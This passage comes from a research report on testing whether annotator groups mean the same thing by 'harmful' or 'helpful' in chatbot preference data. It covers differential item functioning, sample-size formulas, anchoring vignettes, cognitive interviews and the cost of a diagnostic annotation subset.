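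The large improvement from ID numbers also doesn't show that individuals mean different things by words such as "offensive". An ID lets the model learn how strict each person is, and that alone might account for most of the improvement. Orlikowski and colleagues could have checked this by giving the model each annotator's average rating instead of an ID.

A dataset could also pass invariance tests across age, race and gender but fail one between annotators who judge danger and annotators who judge offensiveness, if both kinds are equally common in every demographic group. Cucco and colleagues found something like this when their model split ten annotators with similar backgrounds into two groups that judged racism differently. Small demographic effects are therefore a reason to look for other groupings, such as those inferred from annotators' answers by methods like theirs.

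### Mistake or legitimate view?

Suppose a test shows that one group counts humiliation as harm and another counts only physical injury. If the developer asked annotators about physical injury, the first group misread the instructions, and the developer should make them clearer. If the developer asked only "how harmful is this?", neither group made a mistake. The ratings could be the same in both cases, so the developer can't use a statistical test to determine which case applies.

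Ghafouri and colleagues advise personalising when annotators' values differ, but fixing the question when it is misread. This works for plain misreadings, but less well if people's values determine how they read the question. Citing Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) among others, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves describe concepts like helpfulness as contested because they involve trade-offs that annotators weigh according to their values. "Improving" a question about such a concept can mean choosing one side's view of it.

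Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that researchers who seem to disagree about how to measure fairness often disagree about what fairness is. Better measurement can't settle such a disagreement, but it can show which concept a dataset uses.

A developer can also get a dataset to pass by leaving out what one group cares about. Defining harm as physical injury might make the two groups' ratings comparable, but training a chatbot on them would not teach it to avoid humiliating people. Removing every question that shows DIF could have the same effect if the groups disagree only about the questions on humiliation. Bratt argues that survey data without invariance can be as valid as data with it, because the differences between groups often reflect culture and context, which social scientists want to study. A developer can study these differences too, but still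 has to decide what the chatbot should do.

There can be sensible reasons to give one group's judgments more weight. Its members may recognise a harm that others miss, as people with experience of disability might when a response is pitying, or they may be the people the response would hurt. But sincere and consistent ratings aren't enough to justify the extra weight. If a group rates any criticism of its religion as harmful, a test may show that it rates such criticism differently than other groups do, and the developer must still decide whether a chatbot should avoid it.

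A developer who trains separate scores for injury and humiliation still has to decide how much each one counts, since the chatbot has to give one reply. But the developer then has to state that decision, and people who disagree can object to it directly.

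## How should preference data be collected so that meaning can be tested?

To test whether groups mean the same thing by "harmful" or "helpful", a researcher needs responses that every group has judged, enough annotators in each group, and several questions about each response. Few existing datasets have all three. A developer can include them cheaply by designing a small part of a new dataset for this test.

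### What existing datasets allow

Saakyan and colleagues compared the designs of the eight safety datasets in their analysis. Three of these have not been mentioned earlier in this report. CREHate contains hate speech judgments from five countries, NLPositionality has judgments of 299 texts, and Severity has ratings from eight countries of 66 harmful topics. The table below also includes DICES-350, the set of DICES conversations that only Americans judged. The last column is a rough guide because it assumes that annotators were spread evenly across groups.

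| Dataset | Did groups judge the same responses? | Annotators per response | Annotators per group, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes | 742 | About 93 per country |
| DICES-350 | Yes | 104 | 21 to 25 in most ethnic groups |
| DICES-990 | Yes | 52 | About 26 per country |
| CREHate | Yes | 26 | About 5 per country |
| D3CODE | Yes | 30 | 3 or fewer per country |
| DIVE | Yes for ethnic groups, but not balanced by country | 32 | About 6 per ethnic group |
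| NLPositionality | Not balanced | 18 | 97% of annotators from one cultural zone |
| CulturalFrames | No | 3 | All 3 from one culture |
| PRISM | No | 1 | The person who had the conversation |

PRISM's participants rated only their own conversations, so a higher average in one region could reflect better answers or more generous ratings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that letting people choose their own topics complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power. A researcher could partly fix these problems by asking new annotators from every region to rate the same few hundred stored conversations.

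DICES-350 avoids the problem because all 104 annotators judged every conversation. It also has eight questions about harmful content, so a researcher could test each one for differential item functioning (DIF) by matching judgments on the other seven. But the other seven answers are a poor basis for matching, because the questions cover different kinds of harm and a conversation can be bad in only one way. "Yes" answers are also rare. Aroyo and colleagues report that 33% of the overall labels were "unsafe". If all 16 safety questions were equally and independently likely to get a "yes", each would get one about 2.5% of the time.

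The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is better suited to testing questions because it has ten questions and shared reference comments, but its annotators all worked in the United States.

### How many annotators does a test need?

Suppose annotators answer yes or no, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting DIF at the 5% significance level. Each group must then supply about this many independent ratings per question:

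n = 7.85 × [1/(p_A(1 − p_A)) + 1/(p_B(1 − p_B))] / d²

Here p_A and p_B are the two groups' rates of answering "yes" to matched responses, and d is the DIF in log-odds. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

The ETS categories for moderate and large DIF begin at about 0.43 and 0.64. If group A says "yes" half the time, DIF of 0.43 raises group B's rate to 61%, and detecting it takes about 350 ratings per group. DIF of 0.64 raises group B's rate to 65%, and detecting it takes about 160. Rare answers require many more ratings. If group A says "yes" only 5% of the time, detecting DIF of 0.43 takes about 1,500 ratings per group.

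*Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* suggests at least 200 people per group as a rule of thumb for logistic regression. By the formula above, a test with 200 people per group would detect DIF of 0.64 about 88% of the time, but DIF of 0.43 only 57% of the time. Graded answers help somewhat. *A Simulation Study to Assess the Effect of the Number of Response* (Allahyari, Jafari and Bagheri, 2016) found that moving from three answer categories to five raised the test's power by about 8%. For designs that don't fit a simple formula, a researcher can simulate data with a known amount of DIF and count how often the test detects it. *Sample size planning for complex study designs* works through an example.

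Current datasets fall far short of these numbers for any single response. With 25 annotators per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' rates differed by nearly 40 percentage points.

Pooling the ratings of many responses helps, but ratings from the same annotator aren't independent. If each annotator judges m responses, the number of annotators needed per group is about

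350 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

where ρ is the correlation between an annotator's ratings of different responses on the question being tested, after accounting for the responses themselves and the annotator's other answers.

| Responses per annotator | Annotators per group if ρ = 0.05 | Annotators per group if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 10 | 51 | 98 |
| 50 | 25 | 76 |
| 350 | 19 | 71 |

Once each annotator has given about 50 responses, recruiting more annotators helps much more than collecting more responses from each one. For most ethnic groups, DICES-350 has enough annotators to detect moderate differential item functioning (DIF) only if ρ is close to 0.05 and the question gets a "yes" about half the time.

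Pooling also assumes that DIF is similar for all the pooled responses, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. A researcher should therefore pool only within each kind of response, and needs enough annotators for each kind.

### Shared responses, several questions and repeats

The most useful addition is a set of responses that every annotator judges. It should include several kinds of response, such as insults and dangerous advice, and several levels of harm. Some should be anchors, which are responses that the researcher has independent reason to think every group understands the same way. Responses that split opinion give the most information per rating, so a set of only obvious cases wastes ratings.

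For pairwise choices, the researcher can take four responses to one prompt and show all six pairs to annotators from every group. With two groups, the proportionality test then has two degrees of freedom.

Each response in the shared set also needs at least four questions about the same construct. For danger, these might ask how likely an injury is, how serious it would be, how easily someone could follow the advice, and whether the response should carry a warning. A general question such as "how harmful is this?" should stay alongside these, because its meaning is usually the one in doubt. Helpfulness is made up of separate qualities, so annotators should rate those qualities as well as the overall response.

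Asking the same person the same question twice shows how much disagreement to expect from chance. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated a two-option question within one survey, usually with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. If everyone were equally consistent, each person would choose their usual option about 87% of the time.

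Because the gap is only a few minutes, people have little reason to change their minds, and hardly anyone drops out between the two questions. People could remember their first answer, but in an earlier study with a similar design, none of 9,472 people mentioned seeing a repeated question. Chatbot responses may be more memorable, so an annotation team should put more comparisons between the two questions and ask at the end whether anyone noticed a repeat.

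Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions in separate sessions and treat low consistency as a sign that people have no real preference. Jenke and King disagree, attributing much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions, even when their preferences are real. They also found that improving the wording of four election-survey questions did not significantly change the instability. Discarding every annotator who changes an answer would therefore probably remove many people with real views.

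### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes for surveys in which people rate themselves. Respondents also rate a few invented people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

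In annotation, shared responses already do this job. Vignettes are more useful for data like PRISM's, where people rate only their own conversations. Each participant could also rate the harm in three short, invented exchanges, ordered from mild to severe. The simplest correction replaces the original rating with its position relative to the three vignettes:

| Original rating | New score |
|---|---|
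| Below the first vignette | 1 |
| Equal to the first | 2 |
| Between the first and second | 3 |
| Equal to the second | 4 |
| Between the second and third | 5 |
| Equal to the third | 6 |
| Above the third | 7 |

Suppose one participant gives the three vignettes ratings of 2, 3 and 5 and a chatbot's answer a 4, while another gives the vignettes ratings of 1, 2 and 4 and a different answer a 3. Both answers get a new score of 5. Ties make the position uncertain. If someone rates the first two vignettes and the answer all at 3, the new score could be anything from 2 to 4.

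The correction depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level of harm in each vignette. Response consistency means that people apply the same standards to the vignettes as to their own conversations.

Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested both assumptions on health vignettes, using data from more than 50,000 people in ten countries and a separate survey of about 4,500. Results were encouraging for response consistency, but vignette equivalence failed substantially across countries and socioeconomic groups. They give the example of a character who sees a doctor once a year, which people in rich countries may take as a routine check-up and people in poor countries as a sign of illness.

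Equivalence is also the assumption most likely to fail when groups read a question differently. If group B takes "harmful" to mean offensive, it will give a low rating to a vignette in which a chatbot politely recommends an overdose. The correction will then raise group B's other scores as if the group were lenient. Vignettes can therefore correct for severity (how readily people give high harm ratings) only if the groups already understand the question the same way.

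Vignettes can still help detect a difference in meaning. Checking that most people put them in the right order is a weak test, because groups can agree on the order and still see different amounts of harm. A stronger test sets one vignette's level to zero and compares the groups' estimated distances from it to the others. If group A places the second and third vignettes at 1 and 2 while group B places them at 1 and 0.4, the groups see at least one vignette differently.

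Concrete details help people understand a vignette in the same way, so "ten times the maximum dose" is better than "a dangerous dose". But *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of patients' quality of life, warns that detailed descriptions can make it harder for people to identify with the character, and so to apply the standards they use for themselves. That problem should matter less when people rate chatbot answers. Vignettes also take time to read, which is one reason Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested pictures as an alternative in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

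### Asking people what they meant

In a cognitive interview, an annotator judges a few responses while explaining their thinking. The interviewer then asks them to restate the rating question in their own words, and asks follow-up questions such as "who would be harmed?" or "what would have made you choose a lower rating?" The most informative responses to discuss are those the groups disagree on most, along with a few they agree on.

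A few interviews can reveal common misreadings. If 20% of a group misreads a question, a random sample of ten members has an 89% chance of including someone who does. If only 10% misread it, the chance is 65%, and raising it to 88% takes 20 interviews. Samples this small can't show how common a misreading is, or whether it explains the gap between two groups.

Written reasons are cheaper and can cover more people. Of the comments on the DIVE images that Wang and colleagues analysed, 168 expressed confusion, which the harm ratings alone would not reveal. Comments were optional, so they came disproportionately from people who felt like writing. Requiring a one-sentence reason for a random 5% of judgments would give a more representative sample. Answers to a multiple-choice follow-up question, such as whether the annotator was judging the prompt or the image, would be easier to compare across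 groups.

For datasets in several languages, back-translation can catch plain errors, but it is less likely to catch a word that is translated correctly but has a different everyday meaning in the other language. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues cite studies in which cultural groups understood even "household member" and "chest pain" differently.

A better check is to have bilingual annotators rate responses in one language while randomly varying the language of the question and rating scale. If the same people give higher ratings when the question is in Hindi, the wording is probably the cause. Varying the language of the response separately would show whether translating it also affects ratings. Bilingual people may understand both versions better than monolingual people do, so the developer should still interview some monolingual people.

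### Should the instructions define harm?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks for people's own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one stated view. They randomly assigned 60 people to three sets of instructions for judging whether 200 Twitter posts were hateful:

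| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among any number of annotators. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, so adding a sentence that defines "harmful" may not be enough to make people judge the same thing. The detailed guidelines increased agreement substantially, but the experiment didn't compare demographic groups. Annotators who apply a rule consistently to these posts might also interpret it differently in cases it doesn't cover.

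A difference between groups is a problem for the developer to fix if the instructions are prescriptive, but it may be a real difference in views if they are descriptive. Röttger and colleagues argue that if developers don't choose between the two, the data neither captures a range of views clearly nor reflects one view consistently. Their advice to pick one seems right for preference data, because annotators told to "choose the better response" often have to guess whether the developer wants their own taste or a general standard.

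A developer can measure the effect of a definition by giving it to a random half of each annotator group. If the groups' ratings differ less with the definition than without it, that doesn't prove that annotators had misread the original question, because people can apply a definition they disagree with. Asking them afterwards whether the definition matches their own idea of harm would help distinguish these two explanations.

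### Which test comes first, and what follows from it?

The checks below start with those that need the fewest resources. This order applies once the developer has decided whether to measure responses or annotators' attitudes, and has written the instructions to match.

1. Compare repeated judgments. If a group's repeated choices match hardly more often than chance, clarify the task before comparing that group with others.
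2. Compare the groups on the shared responses, both overall and for each kind of response. For pairwise choices, use the proportionality test. Pool the data if the differences are too small to matter.
3. If one group is stricter by about the same amount for every kind of response, adjust for severity. Skip this adjustment if the aim is to measure attitudes. If pairwise scores are proportional but consistency differs, fit shared scores with a consistency term for each group.
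4. If the gap depends on the kind of response, test the individual questions, with purified anchors. If only one or two questions are responsible, the rest can still link the groups, as in partial invariance.
5. Interview people from each group about the responses and questions with the largest gaps. If they misread the question, rewrite it and collect new answers. If they understood it and hold different values, model the groups separately, or choose one standard and state it in the guidelines.

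At step 2, the developer should pool the data only if the 90% confidence interval for each gap lies between −0.43 and 0.43 in log-odds. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small study will often miss a real difference. If the true gap is zero and answers are evenly split, about 370 independent ratings per group give an 80% chance of meeting that standard for one gap. Even when every comparison passes, the developer should interview a few people, because the tests can't detect a misreading that all the groups share.

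Modelling the groups separately leaves each model with less data to learn from. It also requires a rule for deciding which group's model to use when a response affects people from several groups.

### The cost of a diagnostic subset

Suppose a developer wants to compare four groups on five kinds of response. Each of 100 annotators per group judges 50 shared responses, ten of each kind, and then judges ten of them again. According to the earlier table, this design can detect moderate DIF within each kind if ρ is 0.2 and answers are evenly split. Annotators for DICES-350 took a median of about two minutes per conversation to answer all the questions, so 60 judgments would take about two hours. At the £9 an hour that PRISM paid, the 400 annotators would cost £7,200 before platform fees. Interviewing 15 people from each group for an hour would add £540 and at least 60 hours of a researcher's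 time.

Under the same assumptions, collecting 100,000 single judgments costs £30,000, so the subset would add about 24% to the cost. For a million judgments it would add 2.4%, because the size of the subset doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A developer with less money could compare two groups on the two kinds of response they are most likely to disagree about. This would cost £1,440 if each annotator judges 20 responses and then judges four of them again.
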